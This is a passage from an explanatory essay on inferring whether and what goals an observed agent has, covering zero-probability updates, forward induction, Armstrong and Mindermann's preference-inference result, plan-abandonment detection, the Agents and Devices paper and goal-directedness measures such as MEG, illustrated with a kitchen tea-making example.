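Halpern's update is still undefined if every distribution in the sequence gives the event probability zero, so the observer needs a last theory that allows anything. The observer also abandons $\mu_0$ only after an event that has probability zero under $\mu_0$. Suppose the person does five things in a row that each have one chance in ten thousand under $\mu_0$ and one in two under $\mu_1$. The observer still trusts $\mu_0$. An observer who had given $\mu_1$ a prior of 1% would have changed theories by the second action.

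### A move that should not have happened

Economists developed lexicographic probabilities largely for game theory, where zero-probability events are hard to avoid. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium often implies that some positions in the game never arise. But players may avoid a position because of what someone would do there, so game theorists have to specify what that player would believe if the position did arise.

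*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) uses a well-known example, retold here as a story with illustrative payoffs. Ann can stay at home, which is worth 2 to her, or go out. If she goes out, she and Bob each choose between a concert and a football match without being able to talk. If they meet at the concert, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If they meet at the match, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If they miss each other, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, Bob intends to go to the match, and Ann, knowing this, stays at home. The question is what Bob should believe if he hears instead that Ann has gone out.

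One answer is that the agent made a mistake. Reinhard Selten, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), assumed that players make every possible mistake, or "tremble", with some small probability, and studied what happens as that probability shrinks to zero. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, used a related idea to define sequential equilibrium, which must specify the players' beliefs at every point in the game, including points that the equilibrium rules out. These beliefs must be limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives when every move has a positive probability.

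If Ann slips with probability ε at each decision, she may go out even though she plans to stay at home. Her plan if she does go out is to go to the match, because Bob will be there. She ends up at the concert with probability ε², since that takes two slips, and at the match with probability ε(1 − ε), since that takes only one. Given that she is out, the probability that she is heading for the concert is ε, which goes to zero as slips become rarer. So Bob goes to the match as planned, and Ann was right to stay at home.

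Forward induction gives the opposite answer. Bob assumes that Ann left the house on purpose. She gave up a guaranteed payoff of 2, and the match could give her at most 1. Only the concert could make going out worthwhile, so Bob goes to the concert. If Ann expects this, she goes out, so forward induction rules out the equilibrium in which she stays at home.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi make this precise with the notion of strong belief. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he is certain of it at the start and stays certain as long as her behaviour is consistent with her being rational. In their model, this assumption about Bob and suitable assumptions about Ann together leave only the outcome in which both go to the concert.

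### Slip or purpose in the kitchen

A recognizer that follows Selten would treat the watering as a mistake. If people water the plant by mistake with probability ε whichever goal they have, the numerators in Bayes' rule are 0.5ε for tea and 0.125ε for soup. The ε cancels, so the posterior of tea stays at 0.8 however small ε becomes. This justifies the rule of keeping the last posterior, but only if the mistake is equally probable under both goals. If soup-makers make it with probability ε and tea-makers with probability ε², the posterior of soup tends to 1 as ε goes to zero. The mistake probabilities go to zero in both cases, so taking the limit doesn't determine which case the observer should assume.

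Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, proposes a version of sequential equilibrium that doesn't force a single arbitrary system of beliefs on the players. An observer could similarly report a range of posteriors. If it assumes only that neither goal makes the watering more than ten times as probable as the other does, the posterior probability of tea lies between 0.29 and 0.98. That range is wide, but it is more informative than a report of failure, and the robot can conclude from it that it should probably wait.

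Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found that beliefs obtained as limits of trembles need not fit any single conjecture about the strategies the other players are using. An observer who forms a belief this way may therefore have no single account of the other person's behaviour that supports it.

Under forward induction, the observer would look for a purpose that explains the unexpected behaviour. If somebody fills a kettle and then waters a plant, the most likely reason is that they wanted water for the plant. An observer that can choose only between tea and soup cannot reach this conclusion. It needs a wider set of goals before looking for a purpose can help.

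Battigalli and Siniscalchi describe the same problem in their game. Suppose Bob's model contains only one kind of Ann, who is sure that Bob will be at the match, so going out is never sensible for her. Even if Bob believes she is rational for as long as he can, he has to conclude that she is irrational when she leaves the house, and then he may as well go to the match. If the model also contains a second kind of Ann, who expects to find Bob at the concert, he can still believe that she is rational after she goes out. Bob had to conclude that Ann was irrational because his model included too few possible Anns. For this reason, Battigalli and Siniscalchi prefer models that include every belief a player could hold.

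Even with a full list, a player's behaviour may contradict the account that credits the player with the most rationality. Under Battigalli and Siniscalchi's best-rationalization principle, the observer then weakens its assumptions one step at a time. For example, Bob begins by assuming that Ann is rational and believes that others are too. If her moves contradict that, he still assumes that she is rational, and he gives that up only when no rational player could have moved as she did. A goal recognizer could similarly consider efficient plans for a listed goal first, then wasteful ones, and then goals that aren't on the list.

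Researchers disagree about whether an observer should keep assuming rationality after a surprise. Rothe sees a problem with the standard refinements of equilibrium because players still treat their opponents as rational after seeing them play irrationally. In a kitchen, the action itself often helps the observer decide. If someone switches on a kettle and blows the fuse, a slip is the better explanation, because the action took no more effort than making tea already required and hardly anybody would want a blown fuse. Carrying a full kettle across the room and tipping it over a flowerpot is more likely to be intentional, since it takes several deliberate movements and people do want their plants watered.

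## Does behaviour that fits no listed goal have no goal?

An agent whose trajectory has probability zero under every candidate goal may still have a goal that isn't on the list. Rosa and colleagues take their zeros to mean something similar to having no goal, but their planner includes only one goal, so a path that isn't heading for it may be heading for another.

### When the conclusion follows

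Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the agent has no goal. The observed trajectory $o$ may come from an agent with a listed goal, an agent with an unlisted goal or an agent with none. Each possibility contributes a term to Bayes' rule:

$$A = \sum_{\text{listed } g} P(o \mid g)P(g), \qquad B = \sum_{\text{unlisted } g} P(o \mid g)P(g), \qquad C = P(o \mid N)P(N)$$

$$P(\text{goal-directed} \mid o) = \frac{A + B}{A + B + C}$$

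This probability is 0 only if $A$ and $B$ are both 0 and $C$ is not. That requires three things:

- No unlisted goal with a positive prior predicts the behaviour, so $B$ is 0.
- The observer's model of the agent's beliefs and planning is right, so the zeros that make up $A$ are correct.
- Some no-goal hypothesis has a positive prior and gives the behaviour a positive probability, so $C$ is above 0.

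The zero-probability convention sets only $A$ to 0. An observer who considers only tea and soup has also left out unlisted goals and aimlessness, so $B$ and $C$ are 0 too, and the formula gives 0/0. This observer has in effect predicted that nobody will ever fill the kettle and then water the plant. That prediction was false, but its failure doesn't show whether the person has a goal.

Suppose the observer adds a hypothesis, wandering, that the person picks each action at random from the ten available. Two particular actions in a row then have probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If wandering has a prior of 0.05, its numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Tea and soup still have numerators of 0, so the posterior of wandering is 0.0005/0.0005 = 1. Random choice is a crude model of having no goal, and Orseau and colleagues use a richer one when they compare agents with devices.

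The observer is now certain that the person has no goal, although the behaviour was improbable under wandering. Suppose the person's next six actions exactly follow a plan for tea. The probability of the whole trajectory under wandering is now one in a hundred million, but the posterior probability of wandering is still 1 because the likelihood of tea stays at 0.

Next, the observer adds the goal of caring for the plant, with a prior of 0.02 taken from tea and soup. Someone with this goal would probably fill the kettle and water the plant, so the observer sets the likelihood at 0.9. The numerator is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, compared with 0.0005 for wandering. Caring for the plant gets a posterior of 0.973, and wandering falls from 1 to 0.027. Caring for the plant would be more probable than wandering with any prior above 1 in 1,800.

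### Goals that fit anything

An observer who can add any goal after seeing the behaviour will always find one that fits. This is the main reason to want some default of "no goal".

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how little an observer can learn about an agent's goal from behaviour alone. They represent what an agent wants by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a choice of action for every state. Even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every state, every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces this behaviour. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that behaviour.

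Another of their constructions assumes the agent is perfectly rational and chooses a reward to fit its behaviour. The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the kitchen, this would be a person whose goal is to fill the kettle and then water the plant, for its own sake.

Writers on AI safety have argued about the same point. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that even a creature that just twitches maximizes some utility function. The researcher Rohin Shah concluded that something can maximize a utility function without having a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts his argument in two premises, that all behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

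Inventing a goal to fit each sequence of actions doesn't help the kitchen observer either. There are 100 possible sequences of two actions. Suppose the observer replaces wandering with 100 goals, one for each sequence, and divides wandering's prior of 0.05 equally among them. The goal that matches the observed sequence has a prior of 0.0005 and a likelihood of 1, so its numerator is 0.0005, the same as wandering's. A person whose goal is drawn at random from these 100 is indistinguishable from a person who acts at random, so replacing "no goal" with "some goal" has taught the observer nothing about what the person will do.

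A goal attribution is therefore informative only if it excludes some behaviour. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) builds this requirement into his account of what it is to have beliefs and desires. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer. He contrasts the strategy with astrology, whose prophecies are often so vague that almost any outcome can seem to confirm them.

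When the intentional stance fails, Dennett can use other stances. The design stance predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, so anybody can say when an alarm clock will ring. If the clock is full of liquid helium, one has to use physics to predict what it will do. Similarly, an observer who finds that none of the candidate goals explains a person's behaviour might stop looking for goals and describe the person in some other way.

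Dennett also gives an example where talk of goals is pointless. Saying that a lectern wants to stand still adds nothing to what anybody could already predict. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post about Dennett's theory, objects that he is inconsistent, because he defines an agent as anything the stance can be applied to successfully but then relies on objective limits to when applying it is justified. A Bayesian observer can at least state such a limit by requiring a goal to predict the behaviour better than the no-goal hypothesis does.

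The goal of caring for the plant passes that test. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.9, leaving only 0.1 for the other 99 sequences, and the observer could have written the goal down before the person entered the kitchen. The argument about made-to-measure goals therefore gives no reason to exclude it. Dennett's test doesn't support a verdict on two actions either, because it concerns a system's behaviour as a whole, and the intentional stance works with people almost all the time.

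### Simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that if the observer allows every goal, a preference for simple explanations does not remove the silly ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate it with one short extra step, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that generates the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce the reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does, so an explanation using that reward function is about as simple as an explanation can be.

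The same measure does not distinguish a goal from its opposite. A competent planner who wants tea behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid tea but always chooses the worst action for avoiding it, and the second planner takes hardly more code to describe.

These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider sensible is more complex than the silly ones. For example, a sensible account of a person has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

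Their theorem is sometimes a reason for scepticism about goals, but it also means that behaviour alone cannot show that somebody has no goal, just as it cannot show which goal they have. One of the explanations that fit any behaviour combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards. This describes an agent with no goal, and it fits a person who makes a perfect cup of tea as well as it fits one who wanders about.

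What the observer needs is a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood of behaviour π under a reward function $R$ as

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

where the sum runs over planners $p$. Without $P(p)$ the likelihood is undefined. The zero for watering the plant under tea is thus partly a claim about planners: it is correct only if every planner that would lead a tea-maker to the plant has probability zero.

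Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which desires are likely. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must share some of these assumptions, and experiments on infants and adults suggest what they are. Dennett, for example, attributes to people the desires they ought to have, starting with survival, food and comfort, and requires a special story for a bizarre or harmful desire. By that standard, wanting the plant to live is an ordinary desire, while wanting to perform two actions in a fixed order for no reason would need a lot of explaining.

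### Failing at a goal, or being wrong about the world

An agent can have one of the listed goals and still do something that no sensible plan for that goal would include. The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. The wasp wants sugar, but the hypothesis that it wants to be in the trap fits its behaviour better. Similarly, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent may look as if they are trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about economists who infer preferences from choices, noting that failing to reach an achievable goal does not imply wanting to fail. How well behaviour fits a goal depends on the agent's competence as well as on what it wants.

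The post proposes judging a goal together with the agent's limits, such as imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge or inaccurate beliefs. Consider an animal that gains 2 points from a sweet berry and loses 100 from a poisonous one, but cannot tell them apart. If one berry in ten is poisonous, eating a berry gains it 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2 points on average, so it eats none of them. An observer who can tell the berries apart sees a hungry animal walk past good food. If the observer assumes that the animal can tell them apart too, the observer cannot explain its behaviour as a search for food, even though the animal is choosing as well as it can.

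Something similar may have happened in the kitchen. Suppose the person believes that the first water out of an old pipe contains lead, so they tip the first kettleful over the plant and intend to refill the kettle for tea. Given this belief, watering the plant is part of an efficient plan for making tea, whether or not the belief is true.

Dennett requires a special story for false beliefs as well, which in Bayesian terms means a low prior. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the belief about the pipe, whether they are making tea or soup, and that those who hold it have a 0.9 probability of watering the plant after filling the kettle. The likelihood of the two actions is then 0.0009 under tea and a quarter of that under soup. With only tea, soup and wandering on the list, the posterior probability of wandering falls from 1 to 0.48, so even a belief this rare makes it more likely than not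 that the person has one of the original two goals.

But an observer who can attribute any belief to the agent can explain any behaviour by any goal, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can by inventing planners. The probability of a belief must therefore come from something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain.

### Alarms and abandoned plans

People who build practical goal recognizers have long had to handle behaviour that matches no listed goal, and they often conclude something other than "no goal". In security work, for example, a failed match can suggest that the person has a goal they want to hide.

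Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, describe a system for places such as airports, where examples of attacks are too rare to fill a plan library, so the library contains only normal behaviour. The recognizer looks for plans that match what a person does and, if it finds none, flags the behaviour as anomalous. The method assumes that the library covers all expected normal behaviour.

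They tested the recognizer on the paths of people walking through a room. The library came from 100 simulated noisy versions of one real path, which the program converted into sequences of grid squares 55 cm wide. The test paths included another 100, counted as abnormal, that curved differently towards the end. A tolerance setting let a point just outside a square still count as inside it. With a tolerance of 11 to 15 cm, the recognizer flagged every abnormal path and no normal one. With less tolerance it flagged normal paths as well, and with more it began to miss abnormal ones. So whether a path had "no match" depended partly on a difference of a few centimetres in the tolerance.

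The perfect scores also don't measure timing. At tolerances up to about 12 cm, the average alarm on an abnormal path came before the person had done anything abnormal. Timing was best at 16 cm, where 1% of the alarms came too early and 1% too late.

In another test, on 164 normal walks recorded by a commercial tracking system, the recognizer raised four false alarms, an average of 2.375% across ten trials. That rate is low, but anomalies are also rare. If one walk in a thousand is anomalous and the recognizer catches every one, only about 4% of its alarms will be correct. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka note that there is no generally accepted way to measure confidence in an anomaly, since the observed behaviour is by definition not in the library.

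A failed match may also mean that the agent has given up. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, present a method for detecting this, which they also describe in a patent application, *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*. At each moment the agent has a pending set, the actions that its earlier steps have made possible, and chooses the next one from it. An agent with $n$ goals could drop any combination of them after each action, which gives $2^n$ possibilities to track at every step, each needing a prior. Geib and Goldman avoid this by working out how surprising it would be for an agent who still had the goal to do nothing towards it for so long. From step $s$ to step $t$, the probability is

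$$\prod_{i=s}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{m_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of pending actions at step $i$ and $m_i$ is the number that would contribute to the goal. The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to choose any of them. When the result drops below a threshold, the recognizer concludes that the agent has abandoned the goal.

Suppose the person in the kitchen wants both to make tea and to look after several plants, and always has one pending action for each goal. If the person is equally likely to choose either action, the probability of five plant actions in a row is 0.5⁵, about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, the recognizer would classify the tea goal as abandoned. But the person may only be waiting for the kettle to boil, in which case the two actions were not equally likely. Geib and Goldman say their method does not depend on the assumption of equal choice, but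 a better assumption would require knowing how people fill the time while they wait.

Geib and Goldman considered it insufficient to find that the observations as a whole have a low probability, because this shows that something is wrong with the model but not which goal the agent has dropped. *Detecting commitment abandonment by monitoring sub optimal steps* looks for inefficient steps and dead ends instead, and reports detecting abandonment in nearly all cases. It starts from the premise that agents also take inefficient steps because they are pursuing several goals or cannot find the best plan.

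Some tutoring programs come close to the "no goal" default. According to Geib and Goldman, these programs treat any behaviour that doesn't serve the lesson as a sign that the student's attention has wandered, and try to bring the student back. Geib and Goldman consider this assumption too strong for most other uses, because users have many possible goals. It may be harmless in a lesson, where the program only has to detect whether the student is working on the exercise. It can treat a student who is booking a train ticket as having no goal, even though the student has one.

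### The wording of the goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is an objective answer to whether behaviour has a goal. They criticize, among others, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it optimizes for that outcome. The usual example is a mouse in a maze. If it keeps moving towards the cheese, we can predict its movements by assuming it wants cheese.

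Rajcic and Søgaard then take the cheese away. No route is now better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that walks at random behave alike. Replacing the cheese with a black hole has the same effect, because every route ends in it. MacDermott and colleagues show that a system's goal-directedness towards an outcome it cannot affect is always 0, which seems to exclude such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in the maze without cheese, so strictly speaking all behaviours are equally goal-directed there. And whether the mouse "affects" the outcome in the black-hole maze depends on how one writes the model.

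The problem arises in the kitchen example if the observer's list contains tea, soup, wandering and the goal that the sun should set this evening. Nothing the person does brings the sunset closer, so under that goal the softmax rule gives each of the ten actions a probability of 0.1, whatever the value of β. Two actions then have a likelihood of 0.01, the same as under wandering. With equal priors, wandering and the sunset goal each get a posterior of 0.5, and no further observation can separate them. Adding a goal that makes no difference to the person's behaviour has raised the probability that the person has a goal from 0 to 0.5.

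Whether behaviour fits a listed goal also depends on how specifically the goal is described. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and find no general way to decide. The same watering is unexplained if the observer lists the goal as "a cup of tea", but fits if the observer lists it as "a pleasant half-hour in the kitchen".

They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. This is true of the convention, since behaviour is always unexplained relative to a particular list of goals and a particular model of planning. But some lists can still be better than others. The goal of "a pleasant half-hour" fits the watering, but it would fit almost anything one might do in a kitchen, so it barely helps predict the next action. Caring for the plant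 also fits, and it lets us predict that the person will not put a teabag in the kettle.

Rajcic and Søgaard also warn that a model's failure to measure goal-directedness is not evidence that there is none, and may only show that the model is inadequate. This is too strong for an observer with a good list, because a failed match then makes it more probable that the person has no goal. Suppose that 5% of the people who enter the kitchen have no goal, and that 90% of those do something that fits nothing on the list. Of the people who do have a goal, 10% also fail to match, because their goal is unlisted or because they make a mistake. The probability that a person who fails to match has no goal is then 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32. The failed match has raised it from 0.05, but about two out of three such people still have a goal. "No goal" becomes the more probable explanation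 only if fewer than about 5% of the people with a goal fail to match.

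## What changes when "no goal" is a hypothesis of its own?

An observer who lists "no goal" as a hypothesis has to specify how something without a goal behaves. Many things without goals are easy to predict, so the wandering hypothesis, under which they act at random, describes them poorly. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead ask whether a trajectory is more probable if it comes from an agent pursuing a goal or from a device, which reacts to its inputs according to some rule.

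A falling stone is easier to describe as a device without a goal. Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. For a neural network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of apparently arbitrary weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

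### Agents and devices on a grid

The observer averages the likelihood of the trajectory $o$ over all the devices it considers, weighting each by its prior, and calls the result $M_d(o)$. It does the same for agents and gets $M_g(o)$. Agents and devices each have a total prior of one half, so the halves cancel in Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid o) = \frac{M_g(o)}{M_g(o) + M_d(o)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only the square in front of it and remembers its last move. The square can be empty or contain a wall or one of the four balloons, so with four possible last moves there are 24 possible situations. A device's rule gives a move for each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

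The observer learns the rule as it watches. If the triangle has been in a situation $n$ times and made a certain move $k$ of those times, the device mixture gives that move a probability of $(k+1)/(n+4)$ the next time. Every move starts with probability 1/4, and a move the triangle has made six times out of six has probability 0.7.

An agent wants one of the four balloons, each with a prior of 1/4 among agents. It is ε-greedy, meaning that it makes a best move for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are $A$ possible actions and exactly one is best at each step, a trajectory of $T$ steps with $m$ best actions has the likelihood

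$$P(o \mid g) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}} \left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-m}$$

A trajectory's probability under an agent hypothesis is never zero, even if the agent gets every step wrong. Its probability under a device hypothesis is never zero either, so the posterior is defined for every trajectory.

This changes the result in the kitchen, where wandering had a posterior of 1 because the likelihoods under tea and soup were zero. Suppose instead that a tea-maker is ε-greedy, with one best action out of ten at each step. Filling the kettle is best and watering the plant is not, so the two actions together have a likelihood of 1/54, or 0.0185, under tea, compared with 0.01 under wandering. With priors of 0.475 for tea and 0.05 for wandering, tea is now about 18 times as probable as wandering. If the next six actions all follow the tea plan, tea becomes about 1.5 million times as probable.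 "No goal" can now be the most probable hypothesis only if it predicts the behaviour better than the goals do or starts with a much higher prior.

### What the triangle did

Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood of each run, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. Lower values are better, and a value one point lower means the run is about 2.7 times as probable.

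| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The circles are more than 250 million times as probable under the device mixture, because the triangle soon repeats the same few moves in the same few situations. The straight run is about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture. On the roundabout route, the triangle took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. That route is still nearly 100,000 times as probable under the agent mixture, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device that sees one square ahead would be unlikely to find it.

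The result for the walls leaves open whether the triangle had a goal. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but think this loses its appeal once one has the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but the experiment didn't test this, because the agents on the list could only have balloons as goals. The score of 45.6 therefore shows that the triangle was not looking for a balloon. As with tea and soup, concluding that it had no goal also requires that no unlisted goal predicts its path.

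The random run gets a posterior of 0.92 for device, although neither description fits. A uniform guess, which gives each move a probability of 1/4, scores 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than both. With this guess as a third hypothesis and equal priors on all three, its posterior is 0.95, compared with 0.05 for device and 0.004 for agent. The original 0.92 came from normalizing over only device and agent, which hid how badly both fit.

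### A triangle that changes its mind

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. An agent that wanted a single balloon throughout would have to make many mistakes to take this path, and the agent mixture scores 92.1. The device mixture scores 64.5, so the observer concludes that the triangle is a device, with odds of about a trillion to one.

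Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals, an idea they take from Baker and colleagues. At step $t$ the agent switches goals with probability $1/(t+1)$. For the same path, the agent mixture now scores 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. The first verdict, at trillion-to-one odds, was wrong because the hypothesis set did not include agents that change goals, and the observer could not have detected this omission from the odds.

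The model penalises each goal switch, so it can't explain just any behaviour by assuming that the agent changed goals. A switch at step 20 adds ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 points to the score, which divides the likelihood by 84. Guessing at random among the four moves adds only 1.4 points per step, so explaining a path by a switch at every step would be worse than guessing.

The comparison is a little unfair to devices, though. Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals but didn't let devices switch rules. A device whose rule changed halfway might also have predicted this path better than a fixed one, though it would have to gain 34 points to match the agent.

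### How much the priors matter

The prior probability of one half for an agent matters only in close cases. An observer would have to raise it above 0.92 to conclude that an agent produced the random run. To attribute the straight run to a device, the observer would have to lower it below about 1 in 900.

The priors inside each mixture can matter more. Four goals share the agents' prior, so the magenta balloon starts with a penalty of ln 4 = 1.4 points. If the list contained 1,000 equally probable goals and none of the new ones predicted the straight run, the agent score would rise from 11.3 to 16.8, and the posterior for agent would fall from 0.999 to 0.79. With 4,000 such goals, the two descriptions would be about equally probable. A longer list is more likely to include the true goal, but it makes any particular goal harder to establish from a short trajectory.

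The choice of devices has a similar effect. In theory, the observer could include every device that a computer program can describe and halve its weight for each extra bit in the program. Some of these programs would plan towards goals. Describing an agent as a device would then add at most the length of a general planning program, so the evidence could favour the agent description only by a limited margin. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalizes slow programs. This has the opposite problem, because it penalizes devices for the time they spend planning but doesn't penalize agents for it, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on complicated goals, but the observer can't tell from the behaviour whether doubling is the right amount.

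A later theorem suggests that the verdict depends almost entirely on the priors. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the observer choose both the agent's goal and the world the agent believes it is in. They prove that any deterministic behaviour is then the uniquely best behaviour for some such combination. For example, the wall-following triangle might believe that it could never succeed after missing one turn. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite the 2018 paper, which McGregor also worked on, as an approach it challenges. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can tell agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

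The theorem does not affect the triangle's scores, because those agents know the real grid and want one of four balloons. It shows that the distinction depends on such restrictions on what agents believe and want. McGregor and colleagues suspect that beliefs invented to fit the behaviour are rarely if ever a fruitful explanation, but their framework has no way to rank explanations. A Bayesian prior does rank them, and it can give an elaborate false belief a very low starting probability. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any verdict about agency depends on such choices.

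### Measuring how well a goal predicts

Some later work measures a degree of goal-directedness instead of choosing between agent and device. The best-known example is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). MEG, which Rajcic and Søgaard criticized, scores a goal by how much better it predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

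The measure applies to a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal is a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each level of success an agent could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. In the simple settings they study, this gives a version of the softmax rule, with one policy $\pi_\beta$ for each inverse temperature β. The measure uses whichever β predicts the behaviour best:

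$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, so the second term is the score of a random guess. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that π produces.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative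 score instead.

With β = 0, $\pi_\beta$ is a random guess, so the score can never fall below 0. If no utility function in MEG's class predicts the behaviour, the score is 0, which means that assuming a goal doesn't improve on chance. This avoids dividing by zero or treating the behaviour as impossible. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The score may be misleadingly low if the observer has left out the variable that the system's goal depends on.

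The opposite error is also possible. If the class of utility functions is wide enough and includes functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann could always find a reward that fit. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as positions on a grid. But MEG still compares a goal only with chance, not with a device. If some utility function reproduces the path of a wall-following triangle, the triangle scores highly even if a simple rule predicts the path just as well.

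They tested MEG on a windy 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. As they widened the goal to two, three and four squares, the score changed to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. An easier goal generally gives less evidence of trying, since more policies achieve it by accident. When a program searched for whichever utility function fitted best, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its path better. (The search can miss the best utility function. With a single goal square it found a score of only 34.3 on average, less than the 37.8 for the true goal.)

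Another experiment used an ε-greedy agent. With ε = 0.1, the best-fitting utility function scored 26.1 and the environment's own reward only 2.4. The gap probably arises because a softmax agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while an ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. With ε = 0.8, the scores were 0.10 and 0.001, so the measure hardly separated this agent from one acting at random, although it still chose the best action at least a fifth of the time.

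### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for the goal that best fits a policy. They ask how often the policy would be the best one if somebody chose the goal at random. They compare two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy at random. The other assigns random rewards, each between −1 and 1, and then finds a best policy for them. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

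$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{best for random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{picked at random})}$$

With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. If one in 100,000 sets of random rewards yields a certain policy, then $G$ is about 10 for that policy. Another version uses sparse rewards, where most states or moves have none. This favours simple goals, such as reaching one particular place.

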